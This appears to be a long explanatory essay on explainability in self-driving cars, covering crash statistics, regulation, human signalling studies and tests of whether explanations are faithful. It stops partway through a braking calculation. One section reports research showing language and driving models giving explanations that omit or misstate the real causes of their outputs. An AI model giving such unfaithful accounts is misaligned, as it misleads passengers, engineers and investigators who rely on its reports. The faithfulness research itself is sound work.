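In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

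This is the closest real case to the unseen child in earlier sections, and the perception system detected the child as soon as the child was visible. The semantic program could not have done better, because the child had no track before then. A planner that allows for unseen road users might have slowed the car as it passed the SUV. Many parents would also have slowed down, with a school nearby and children around.

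### Averages against rare cases

People draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, as saying that millions of miles of data should count for more than one viral video. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a critic who compares this reasoning to that of a drug company that excuses deaths in a trial because cancer would have killed people anyway. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

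A little arithmetic shows why they can both be right. A car's overall crash rate $R$ adds up over every kind of situation $s$:

$$R = \sum_s f_s\, c_s$$

Here $f_s$ is how often the situation comes up per million miles, and $c_s$ is the chance that it ends in an injury crash. Suppose a situation comes up once in five million miles, and the car injures someone every time. This adds 0.2 to the rate. If Waymo's rate rose from 0.67 to 0.87, its cars would still have 77% fewer injury crashes than people, so a car can fail every time in a rare situation and still have an excellent average.

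By the same calculation, a rule that eliminated this failure would bring no overall benefit if its false alarms made all other injury crashes 30% more common. Common situations have a greater effect on the total number of people hurt.

Crash rates miss some failures. A car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone, or enters a closed road and comes out again, adds nothing to $R$. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars performed badly enough for California to intervene. Near misses matter more for a fleet than for a single driver because every car runs much the same software. Two cars hit the same pickup, and three drove into the same closure. One correction can also fix every car at once, although the school bus and construction failures recurred after Waymo thought it had fixed them.

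The list of failures is weak evidence for semantic vision, though. People remember these cases because they were strange or terrible, and nobody has counted the times when a trained network handled something just as strange. Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel fell off. No car that uses semantic vision has driven a comparable distance, so there is no list of its odd failures yet.

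It is also too easy to think of a rule after a crash, as Gilpin did for the one in Tempe. A fairer test is whether already published rules would have covered the case. The program that Suchan and colleagues described in 2021 doesn't clearly pass for any of these failures. It specialises in road users who disappear behind others and reappear, and none of the failures depended on that. The broader idea of explicit common sense does better, since "attached things move together" and "a new label doesn't make a new object" are general, obvious and easy to state in advance. However, the companies fixed both problems without adopting semantic vision.

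Waymo could settle more of this by publishing how many stopped school buses, lane closures and police blockades its cars meet, and how often they respond correctly to each. Researchers could then compare the success rate in each situation with the rate for people and, in simulation, with the rate for a car that has the rules.

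## Who needs explanations, and whether the explanations are true

Regulators could learn from a success rate how often Waymo's cars obey the law at stopped school buses, but not why a particular car drove past one. A passenger in that car would want to know within seconds whether to worry. An engineer reviewing the recording the next morning would want to know which part of the software failed. Suchan and colleagues want semantic vision to help both, along with investigators, insurers and licensing authorities. These people need different information at different times, and an explanation that satisfies one may mislead another.

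### Passengers

Koo and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015). They put 64 people in a driving simulator whose car sometimes braked by itself, and varied the spoken message that came just before it braked. A "how" message described the action, such as "The car is braking", and a "why" message gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead". People who heard only "how" messages drove poorly. Drivers preferred the "why" messages and drove better with them. Those who heard both drove most safely, but also had more negative feelings.

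Those people were still driving, so a good message could help them steer or brake. A robotaxi passenger does neither, so the main benefits are comfort and trust. Timing seems to matter for trust. Du and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested 32 people in a simulator and found that they trusted the car more when it explained its actions before taking them. Their anxiety and workload didn't change.

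In an emergency, there is often no time to explain an action before taking it. In the hidden-car example, the semantic program had about three-quarters of a second's notice, too little for anyone to hear and understand a sentence. Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Blocks*, add that explanations given during an action, or shortly before it, demand more of the listener, and they recommend giving only the most important cause.

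Their own study examined the language of explanations in BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with written reasons. They used votes from three copies of a GPT model to sort the explanations into 32 kinds of situation, and the results matched human labels 91% of the time. The explanations also used a small number of sentence patterns, with different words for different situations. A car may therefore be able to talk to its passengers without a language model, by filling in a template such as "slowing for ..." from an event log.

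However, the people who wrote the BDD-X explanations were watching the videos and weren't the drivers. They wrote what sounded natural to an onlooker, who may be wrong about why the driver slowed down. A car trained on their sentences would learn to give plausible explanations, but not necessarily true ones.

In *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), Kaufman and colleagues tested how people respond when a self-driving car's explanations are wrong. In a simulated driving study with 232 people, they added errors to the explanations but kept the driving the same. The errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with its explanations and less confident in its ability. Participants even rated its driving as worse. These effects were larger when the errors were more serious or when more harm was possible in the situation.

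Whether that loss of trust is sensible depends on where the explanation comes from. Suppose a car says it is slowing for a cyclist when the road is empty. If the explanation reflects what its perception software detected, the passenger has learned about a real fault. If a separate language model made it up afterwards, the perception may be fine and the passenger is worried about the wrong thing. The passenger can't tell these cases apart. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because fluent and sensible explanations could lead passengers to trust a car whose perception is poor.

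### Engineers, crash investigators and courts

An engineer has the recording, the software and plenty of time, and can rerun the same few seconds with one thing changed. Written explanations are of limited use for this. The engineer needs the values passed between parts of the software, and a way to find similar cases among millions of hours of driving. An event log helps with the search even if some entries are wrong, because the engineer will look at the video anyway.

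Crash investigators need to reconstruct one event, often months later, and they can't rely on the company's account of it. A record that the company can't edit is more useful to them than a well-written explanation. Jang compared crash descriptions with vehicle damage and found that operators' wording often obscured which vehicle had struck the other. Cruise omitted the dragging of a pedestrian from its account to the federal regulator.

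Investigators used the NTSB's log of the Uber crash to work out that the software discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history each time it gave her a new label. The car contained no logic program and produced no explanations in English, but investigators could work this out because its modular software stored its conclusions in terms that people could read.

Learned systems can store such conclusions too, as Waymo's model does when it outputs objects and their attributes. Whether a car records readable conclusions therefore matters more to an investigator than whether it uses hand-written rules. A pure end-to-end network with no such outputs would leave the investigator with only video and steering commands.

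A court usually has to decide whether somebody is liable. A log may show that the car lost track of a cyclist, but the court may also want to know whether the company had seen the same fault before and whether a reasonable design would have avoided it. Internal emails and test reports could be better evidence on both points than anything the car recorded.

### What the German ethics commission asked for

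Suchan and colleagues say that combining vision with explicit knowledge would help companies fulfil "essential legal and ethical responsibilities involving explainability". Their main evidence is a set of 20 propositions from a German government commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), which the country's transport ministry (BMVI) published. A former constitutional judge led the 14-member commission, which included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

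Most of the propositions are about safety, liability, personal data and unavoidable accidents. These come closest to asking for explanations:

- An independent public agency should collect the lessons of accidents (rule 8).
- The public is entitled to information about the technology, and guidance on how to program the cars should be as transparent as possible and open to independent review (rule 12).
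- It must always be clear whether the person or the car is in control, and the car should store a record of this, especially when control passes from one to the other (rule 16).
- To communicate efficiently and safely, the systems should adapt to how people communicate, rather than the other way round (rule 17).

None of these rules requires a car to explain what it perceived or why it acted. Rule 18 allows cars to keep learning while they drive if this makes them safer and they meet the safety requirements, so the commission had no objection in principle to learned behaviour. It suggested that companies give relevant scenarios to a neutral body for use in common standards and tests. A searchable event log could help companies find those scenarios, which is a practical rather than a legal argument for semantic vision.

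The propositions are also non-binding ethical guidance, as is the European guidance on "explicability" and "transparency" that Suchan and colleagues (2025) cite. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) made recommendations on explainability as independent experts for the European Commission.

### What the law requires

Binding rules on self-driving cars have arrived since then, or are about to:

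| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main demands on companies |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Adopted in June, expected to take effect in January 2027 | Audited safety management, a safety case, recorded data, reports of incidents |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Safety management, tests, recorded data, reports on cars in service |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but the full scheme is not yet running | Authorisation against a safety standard, sharing of data, cooperation with investigators |
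| US Standing General Order | In force | Crash reports |

The UN rules matter most because so many countries will use them. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the first, cars approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to it, but they took part in the vote under the second. The Secretary-General received the draft regulation under the first agreement on 28 July (United Nations, 2026). The draft counts as adopted unless enough members object within six months of being notified.

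The rules centre on the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. For example, a company might claim that its car copes with pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, argue that the car always drives slowly enough to stop, and offer simulations, track tests and road data as evidence. A safety case explains why the company trusts the car in general, but not why the car braked on a particular occasion.

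UN News (2026) reports that companies must also have their safety management audited over the system's whole life and show that their test methods, including simulations, are credible. The car must detect and respond to objects around it, but Sidley notes that the rules don't prescribe a technology for doing so. A learned network and a logic program therefore face the same test. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that once the cars are on sale, companies must report critical and significant occurrences.

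The data recorder, known as DSSAD (data storage system for automated driving), is the part that comes closest to an explanation. It records when the automated system switches on or off, when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back to a safe state. During a collision or similar event, it also stores the car's movements and sensor information. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research body TRL, treats this record as key to working out what caused an incident. It calls for secure storage, protection against tampering and access for authorised people.

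An April correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. That window would have covered all of Uber's log, which began 5.6 seconds before the impact. The images would also show a cyclist going behind a turning car two seconds before a crash. But they would not show how the software interpreted them, which an investigator also needs to know.

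In February, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed how the recorder should treat "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). A list of detected objects would show whether the software had found the cyclist, but not why it had missed the cyclist or what it had inferred while the cyclist was hidden.

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and has the same kinds of requirements. The AI Act requires transparency for high-risk AI, but it largely leaves cars to their own approval rules.

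Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. They would be natural users of an event log, though the Act doesn't require one. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

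American federal rules require less. Under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order, as amended in 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. The report describes the crash but needn't give the software's reasons. In October 2026, the agency presented an outline of possible guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The proposed chapters cover safety cases, roadworks, emergency responders and data reporting, but none is about explaining a car's decisions.

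The legal premise for semantic vision is therefore weak. These legal rules require evidence that the car is safe and records of what happened, and a company can supply both without explaining its car's perception. Readable rules in the car's software might make a safety case easier to write, because the company could point to the rule that covers hidden road users. The company would still have to show that the car avoids hitting them.

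### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

A false explanation can be just as sensible as a faithful one, so reading an explanation isn't enough to tell which it is. The usual test is to change something and see what else changes.

Suppose a model writes a reason $r$ about a scene $s$ and then chooses an action $a = f(s, r)$. A tester can keep the scene and replace the reason with a different one, $r'$. If

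$$f(s, r') = f(s, r)$$

for every replacement the tester tries, the written reason probably had no influence. Say the car slows down and writes that it is yielding to a cyclist hidden by the turning car. The tester replaces this with "the road ahead is clear" and runs the model again on the same images. If the car slows down exactly as before, the words were decoration.

The tester can also change the scene, for example by removing the cyclist from the earlier frames. If the car was really slowing for the cyclist, it should no longer slow down, and its explanation should change too. But the turning car's bumper may also have been close enough to make the car slow down. Removing the cyclist would then make no difference, even though the software took the cyclist into account. A careful tester would remove each cause separately and then both together.

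Turpin and colleagues showed why such tests are necessary in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hidden hint, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". The models followed the hint, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Those models are now outdated, but the experiment showed that a detailed explanation can leave out the real cause of an answer.

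Song and colleagues applied a similar test to driving in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They trained models that write their reasoning before planning a path. Planning scores changed only a little when they removed the reasoning, but fell a lot when they removed the data on the car's own motion and its route. They concluded that the reasoning was mostly a by-product. An earlier study by He and colleagues had similarly found that images made little difference to a driving model's path on ordinary recorded drives once the model had data on how the car had been moving.

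Testing whether an explanation agrees with the planned path is a weaker test. NVIDIA's matching reward made Alpamayo-R1's explanations fit its planned path more often, and the best monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* could often detect when the two disagreed. Disagreement is good evidence that something is wrong, but agreement proves much less, because the words and the path could both come from the same features of the image without either affecting the other. A model rewarded for agreement may also learn to describe its path well, whatever caused that path.

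### CARE-Drive: do models respond to reasons?

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether a model's decision changes when people give it reasons. The test is based on a real drive in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist for a long time because a double solid line made overtaking illegal, even though the opposite lane was empty. In earlier interviews, most experts on automated vehicles had said the car should overtake.

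The test used GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. Each model received a still image from the CARLA simulator and a text description with speeds, distances and how long the car had been waiting. It had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. In some runs, the instructions also included 13 kinds of reason that the experts had mentioned, such as safety, legality, comfort and fairness, with physical safety always first. The team ran each version 30 times.

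Every model stayed behind in every run when it wasn't given the reasons. GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs when it was given them, and in all 30 when it was also told to reason step by step. The smallest model never overtook with the reasons alone, but did in 8 to 11 runs when it was also told how to reason.

The reasons clearly affected the decision, since nothing else in the prompt had changed. But the instructions may have worked by implying that breaking the law was sometimes acceptable, in which case the content of the 13 reasons hardly mattered. A control with a different list, or the same list in a different order of priority, would help distinguish these possibilities.

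The second stage looked at particular facts. Suryana and colleagues added an oncoming car and varied how soon it would arrive, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist, and how much the model could write. This made 120 combinations, again with 30 runs each. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how each factor changes a probability. For an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7, the fitted chance of overtaking is

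$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-1.953 + 3.015)}} \approx 0.74$$

where −1.953 stands for the starting conditions and 3.015 for the longer gap. These are the results when one factor changes at a time:

| Condition | Fitted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, not 1.7 | 74.3% |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
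| 24 seconds behind the cyclist, not 12 | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

(The first figure is too high. In the actual runs, the model hardly ever overtook with only 1.7 seconds to spare.)

The model responded sensibly to the size of the gap. The hurried passenger had the opposite effect to the one the team expected, and the time spent behind the cyclist had no significant effect. The limit on the length of the explanation had the largest effect, although it has nothing to do with the road. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, one version of GPT-4.1 overtook in 28 of 30 runs when there was no length limit, and in none when it had to be brief.

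This may be because the model needs to write at length to weigh the reasons, so that the writing contributes to the decision, or because the request for brevity pushes it towards the cautious answer. Either way, a request for a shorter explanation could change how a car drives, which is alarming if passengers can set the length. A car maker would have to separate the text the model reasons with from the text the passenger hears, and then show that the second matches the first.

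Suryana and colleagues checked 360 explanations from the runs in which the model had the reasons, and every one included a statement that crossing the line was illegal, whether the model overtook or stayed behind. An investigator who read "crossing the line is prohibited" therefore could not tell from that statement how much the law affected the model's decision.

Suryana and colleagues treat the 28 overtakes in front of an oncoming car as strong agreement with expert judgement, but the experts' advice was about an empty lane. With an empty lane, the same version overtook in only 23 of 30 runs. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of extra caution when a car was coming. The team had also chosen this version because it agreed with the experts, so its agreement is partly a result of that choice.

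CARE-Drive's abstract describes the test as showing whether reasons "causally influence" behaviour, while its discussion says that it makes no causal claim. The experiment showed that adding reasons changed the models' decisions, but it did not test whether the models' explanations gave the true causes of those decisions. The models were general-purpose ones that looked at still images and took about 18 seconds to produce a long answer. The method would be more informative if applied to a model that drives, such as Alpamayo.

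### The same test on a logic program

A logic program makes this kind of test easy, because a tester can delete a rule and rerun the solver on the same facts. The car that disappeared behind the bus at frame 235 is a good test case.

If the tester deletes the event `hides_behind`, the solver still has to put the track on hold, because no detection matches the car. It then uses the other permitted explanation, that the detector missed the car, and the tracks in that frame stay the same. If the tester deletes both events, the solver has no valid answer, because every track on hold needs an explanation.

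The choice affects what the program does next. It predicts where a car will reappear, and warns the control system, only if it has recorded that something is hiding the car. Deleting `hides_behind` would therefore remove the warning. In busier scenes, the events can also affect which detection the program matches to which track, because Suchan and colleagues use the likelihood of each event to help choose between matches.

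The events therefore pass the test as explanations of the program's own reasoning, although a particular event may matter less than the log implies. A language model's account of its driving has no comparable guarantee. But an explanation can be faithful to the program's reasoning and still be false. Under the looser rule in the 2025 release, for example, the program could conclude that a cyclist was behind a bus when the cyclist was in front of it, and the log would record that conclusion accurately. An investigator who also had the camera images could see the mistake, so the event log and the recorder that the UN rules require would be more useful together than either is alone.

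The explanation also leaves out how the detector produced its output. YOLOv3 reported a bus with 99% confidence and no car, and the solver started from that output. The event `missing_detections` records that the detector failed to report something, but not whether the cause was glare, an odd angle or a gap in the training data. To find the cause, an engineer would have to test the network itself, for instance by covering parts of the image or changing the lighting. For the Uber crash, an event log might have shown that the system's label for Herzberg kept changing, but it would not have shown why.

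It also ends before the car's decision, which a separate planner makes. Suppose the car brakes just after a warning about a hidden cyclist. The passenger display might show "slowing for a hidden cyclist", and every entry in the event log would support this. But the planner may have braked because the turning car was too close, not because of the warning. To find out, an engineer would have to run the planner again without the warning and see whether the car still brakes.

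## What studies of human road users add

Rerunning the planner can show why a car braked, but not whether a human driver would have braked there or what a cyclist expected the car to do. To answer these questions, Suchan and colleagues want AI researchers to work with psychologists, designers and specialists in human-computer interaction (how people use and understand machines). They are most interested in slow, complex city traffic, where people often have to work out among themselves who goes next.

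*Towards a Human-Centred Cognitive Model of Visuospatial Complexity in Everyday Driving* (Kondyli, Bhatt and Suchan, 2020) describes a method for studying human road users. Researchers collect videos of real streets, pick out hazardous or demanding events, and rebuild them in virtual reality. They can change one feature of a scene at a time and measure where people look and how they drive. The results should help researchers choose and grade test scenes for self-driving software.

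### Test scenes chosen by content

Suchan and colleagues want a test set to cover a deliberate range of situations, instead of simply growing with the miles driven. They used six kinds of safety-critical situation in 2021:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Overtaking | One vehicle overtakes another in front of the car |
| Hidden road user | An obstacle such as a van may be hiding someone |
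| Reduced visibility | An object in front of the car blocks part of the view |
| Sudden stop | The vehicle ahead stops abruptly |
| Blocked lane | An object blocks the lane |
| Leaving a parked vehicle | A person climbs out of a parked vehicle |

The six situations came from a behavioural study of everyday driving. Suchan and colleagues used published accident research, including reports from the German Insurance Association, to judge which situations were dangerous. They don't present the six as a complete list and doubt that one is possible.

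Choosing scenes by content is most useful for rare situations. If a situation comes up once in five million miles, a fleet has to drive about 150 million miles to meet it 30 times, whereas a simulator can produce 30 versions in an afternoon. Chosen scenes are therefore a quick way to estimate how often a situation ends in a crash. Road driving can also show how often the situation comes up, which chosen scenes can't because somebody decided how many of each kind to include. It also turns up situations that nobody thought to list.

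Accident reports are also limited as a source of scenes because they mostly describe how people crash. Waymo's cars have had trouble with a towed pickup truck and with stopped school buses, and neither fits well into any of the six categories.

### A scheme for roadside interaction

Situations with hidden road users or sudden stops depend mainly on where things are, but many others depend on what people communicate to each other. *Multimodality on the Road* (Kondyli and Bhatt, 2020) proposes a scheme for describing this communication, so that researchers can compare scenes and rebuild them with small variations.

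The scheme separates explicit signals from implicit ones. A wave, a nod or a shout is explicit, while a change of pace or direction is implicit because it has a practical purpose but other people also read meaning into it. A signal is also formal if traffic rules define it, such as a cyclist's arm signal before a turn, or informal if it depends on local custom, such as a flash of the headlights to give way. People can make either kind with their bodies or with a device such as a horn.

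The scheme also has five levels of what Kondyli and Bhatt call social attention. For a pedestrian and a driver at a crossing, they are roughly as follows:

- *Individual*: the pedestrian pays attention to the crossing and the car.
- *Monitoring*: the pedestrian also watches what the driver is paying attention to.
- *Common*: the pedestrian can tell that the driver is paying attention to both the crossing and the pedestrian.
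- *Mutual*: each pays attention to the other, and their eyes may meet, but neither is trying to communicate.
- *Joint*: they make eye contact in order to communicate, or exchange signals in some other way, and both know that they are dealing with each other.

One of their worked examples is a pedestrian with a pushchair on a zebra crossing over a two-lane road. A car is approaching in each lane:

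| What happens | Type of signal | Level of attention |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian turns towards the first driver and makes eye contact, and the driver slows down | Explicit, informal, made with the body | Joint |
| The pedestrian looks straight ahead and walks on | None | Joint attention ends |
| The pedestrian notices that the second driver is still coming, stops, sticks out a leg and frowns | Explicit, informal, made with the body | Monitoring, by the pedestrian only |

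The pedestrian protested with a leg and a frown because both hands were on the pushchair. Software trained to look for a raised hand would have missed this. Kondyli and Bhatt built two variations of the scene in virtual reality. In one, the pedestrian notices the second driver and gestures, which leads to mutual attention. In the other, the second driver notices the pedestrian and slows down, and they reach only common attention.

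The labels aren't entirely consistent. The general description gives eye contact as an example of implicit interaction, but the analysis of the zebra crossing codes it as explicit. Two people labelling the same video could easily disagree, and a network trained on their labels would learn the inconsistency.

It's also doubtful how much of this the second car needed. A car that detects a person on a zebra crossing should give way whether or not the person frowns. The scheme is more useful for some other scenes on their list, such as a pedestrian standing near a crossing and talking on the phone, with no clear intention to cross. There, the direction of the head and a small step forward may be the only evidence of what the person will do next.

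### What drivers notice in a complex street

A driver has to notice a signal before it can have any effect, and that gets harder as a street fills up. Kondyli and colleagues call the amount of varied and moving information in a scene its visuospatial complexity. Their model combines measures of quantity, such as clutter and the number of colours, measures of structure, such as symmetry and repetition, and movement. Order can offset clutter, so a neat row of identical trees should add less complexity than the same number of assorted objects.

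The group tested the effect on drivers in a virtual-reality experiment published in 2023. The analysis covered 80 people, with an average age of 25, who wore a headset with an eye tracker and drove with a real steering wheel and pedals. Each drove through streets of low, medium and high complexity, in one of three orders, with a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour.

During the drive, 72 things changed, and participants pressed a button when they noticed a change. Half of the changes were in somebody's behaviour. Some of these mattered for driving, such as a pedestrian on the pavement suddenly turning towards the road, and others didn't, such as a pedestrian falling over on the pavement. The other half were impossible changes to objects, such as a parked car switching colour. Each behaviour change was paired with an object change that came 0 to 8 seconds later.

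Participants detected 55.9% of the changes overall. They noticed about 37% of the changes to objects, which implies that they noticed roughly three-quarters of the changes in behaviour. Part of that difference comes from the study's design, because the object always changed after the behaviour or at the same moment. Participants detected the object's change 24.8% of the time when both changes happened at once and 43.8% of the time when it came two seconds after the change in behaviour.

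Detection got worse as the streets became more complex, but by very different amounts:

| Type of change | From low to medium complexity | From medium to high complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that mattered for driving | −3.9% | −9.0% |
| Behaviour that didn't matter | −4.8% | −22.7% |
| Property of an object | −7% | −15% |

In the low- and medium-complexity streets, participants were about equally good at noticing behaviour that mattered and behaviour that didn't. In the high-complexity streets, they were clearly better at noticing what mattered. Their average speed fell from 26 kilometres an hour in the simplest streets to 18 in the most complex, and they looked at more things, each for less time. The researchers conclude that drivers compensate for complexity by ignoring what is least important.

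The eye tracker also showed that people can look at something without noticing it. In 31.2% of cases, participants looked at the place both before and after the change but didn't press the button. For behaviour that mattered, the figure stayed at about 26% however complex the street was. The researchers suspect that some of these participants noticed what happened but were busy braking for the pedestrian and didn't treat the event as a "change" to report.

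A few of the other results are harder to interpret. In the last second before a change, participants looked at people who were about to do something relevant for an average of 26 milliseconds, compared with 12 for the others. The researchers call this anticipation, but they had designed the two groups of pedestrians to behave alike until the change, so it isn't clear what participants could have been anticipating. The average of 632 "brake hits" in five and a half minutes is also odd, because nearly two a second is hardly possible if each one was a separate press of the pedal.

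People told to watch for changes are probably more alert than ordinary drivers, and traffic in virtual reality can't hurt them. Kondyli's *Change Blindness and Anticipation in Naturalistic Driving*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports a larger virtual reality experiment with 150 people. High complexity again made drivers miss more, and they again prioritized critical events. They also did worse when events came a second apart or lasted between 5 and 10 seconds. Visual cues improved their anticipation, detection and reaction times. The abstract doesn't give the size of any of these effects.

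Cameras don't get distracted as drivers do, but the semantic program has a comparable limit, since it needs half a second to process a frame with 50 tracks. Drivers cope with overload by concentrating on whoever might get in their way and by slowing down. The published rules include neither strategy, but a car could use both. Its software could reason first about the tracks closest to its path, and its planner could reduce speed whenever the scene contained more than the software could process in time.

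### How often people signal

The emphasis on gestures and eye contact is easier to question, because several teams have counted how often people use them. Observers at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens recorded 701 interactions between pedestrians and vehicles. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles sounded a horn or flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers made a hand gesture, and so did about 6% of pedestrians. The movement of the cars was much more informative. At a zebra crossing in Munich, 74% of drivers slowed down and 56% stopped.

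Most of the pedestrians, 89%, looked towards the approaching vehicles, but that doesn't mean they made eye contact. The observers had planned to record eye contact but dropped the idea after a pilot because they couldn't tell with certainty when it happened. Of those interviewed straight after crossing, 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross. About half of those interviewed in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

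These streets had a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. At that speed a driver's face is hard to see until the car is close, and people may well signal more in the slow, crowded streets that interest Suchan and colleagues. But Kondyli and Bhatt found more implicit than explicit interactions even in their own collection of street scenes.

Cyclists signal more than pedestrians do. Al-Taie, Abdrabou and colleagues (2023), in *Keep it Real*, watched 414 encounters between cyclists and drivers in Glasgow. In 231 of them, or 56%, the two interacted, meaning that at least one changed their behaviour because both were about to need the same space. The share depended heavily on the type of road:

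| Place | Encounters | Share with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with traffic lights | 124 | 25% |
| Cyclist changing lanes | 94 | 64% |
| Junction without traffic lights | 120 | 68% |
| Roundabout | 52 | 75% |
| Cycle lane that ends in traffic | 24 | 83% |

Cyclists who were changing lanes often used arm signals and looked over their shoulders. Drivers didn't reply with gestures or nods, and mostly just adjusted their speed. At junctions without traffic lights, both sides used a wider mixture of hand gestures, facial expressions, voices and changes of speed. (The count of social signals in this study includes movements of the head. A glance over the shoulder is therefore a signal, even if the cyclist only wanted to see what was coming.)

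Al-Taie and colleagues also gave eye trackers to 12 bicycle commuters and recorded 171 encounters with vehicles. At junctions with traffic lights, 13.7% of the cyclists' looks at vehicles, signs and road markings went to windscreens or side windows, where they might have seen the driver. The share was 24.9% at roundabouts and highest, at 27.6%, in narrow places where a cyclist and a driver met head-on. Cyclists seem to look for the driver when nothing else shows who should go first, although a look at a window doesn't prove that the driver looked back.

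Drivers on a motorway signal differently because they can rarely see each other's faces. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, summarise a 2025 study by Felbel and colleagues, in which German drivers kept a spoken diary of lane changes. Of the communication they described, 45% concerned the context, such as the gaps between vehicles, 42% was implicit, such as a car drifting towards the next lane, and 13% was explicit, mainly indicators. Excluding context, explicit signals still made up about a quarter of what drivers took from other vehicles.

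Experiments that hide a car's driver, so that the car seems to drive itself, also suggest that eye contact matters less than people think. Lee and Domeyer report one by Berge and colleagues in which only 30% of cyclists noticed unprompted that the car had no visible driver, though 98% did when prompted. If most of the cyclists had been relying on the driver's eyes, more of them would have noticed without prompting.

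### When explicit signals still matter

Uncommon signals can still be important. If 6% of pedestrians gesture, a car that passes 100 pedestrians in a day will encounter about six gestures, and some will contradict what it would otherwise have predicted. For example, a pedestrian standing at the kerb may wave the car on. A car that can't recognise the wave may keep waiting, and one that misreads it may drive off as the pedestrian steps out.

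Signals also become more common as people get closer. Lee and Domeyer describe work by Pipkorn and colleagues, who analysed sequences of movement, looking and waving between American drivers and pedestrians. Both sides exchanged cues in 60% of the encounters, usually early on, and later only one side was still sending any. Moving drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues least often at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the rules already set who goes first. The Glasgow figures for traffic lights fit this pattern.

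A cyclist's arm signal shows that the cyclist intends to turn before they change direction. Some explicit signals also have legal force. For example, a police officer can overrule a green light with a hand signal. Kondyli and Bhatt include a scene with an officer directing traffic, and say that explicit signals were more common in hazardous situations. They also point out that people need longer to process an explicit signal, so it has to come early enough to be useful.

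A car's signals to other people carry their own risk. Several companies and research groups have proposed external displays that signal to pedestrians that the car is giving way. Lee and Domeyer report a virtual-reality test by Lau and colleagues in which pedestrians started crossing earliest when a car had such a display. But when the car showed the display and didn't give way, three of 31 participants crossed unsafely, while none did when a car without the display didn't give way. International guidance now recommends that any such display match the car's movement, give no advice, and use at most three messages.

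### From people to software

For most encounters, then, software has to model what people infer from movement. *Explaining Human Interactions on the Road by Large-Scale Integration of Computational Psychological Theory* (Markkula et al., 2023) presents a model of drivers and pedestrians at crossings. Each simulated person estimates what the other intends, works out which action would have the best outcome, and acts once enough evidence has built up. The full model reproduced several patterns in real crossings that simpler versions couldn't, and predicted the outcomes in a dataset it had not been fitted to.

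A small example shows how movement can work as a signal in a model like this. Suppose a pedestrian thinks there is an even chance that a car will give way. Cars that are going to give way slow down early 90% of the time, and cars that aren't do so 20% of the time. When the car slows down early, the pedestrian's estimate should become

$$P(\text{gives way} \mid \text{slows early}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.82$$

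A planner could use the same calculation to decide how early to brake so that the pedestrian understands. This may not always work. Lee and Domeyer mention a simulator experiment by Mohammad and colleagues in which automated cars slowed very briefly to signal their intention, and the human drivers waiting to overtake responded no differently. The slowdowns may have been too slight to notice in a simulator.

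Engineers also use models of people to judge a car's performance after a crash. Waymo did this after the Santa Monica crash, when it compared its car's impact speed of under 6 miles an hour with about 14 for a modelled human driver. How much quicker than a person the car would have to be depends on some simple mechanics. If both braked from 17 miles an hour (7.6 metres per second) at 7 metres per second squared, the extra braking distance $\Delta d$ that separates the two impact speeds is

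$$\Delta d = \frac{6.26^2 - 2.68^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 2.3 \text{ m}$$

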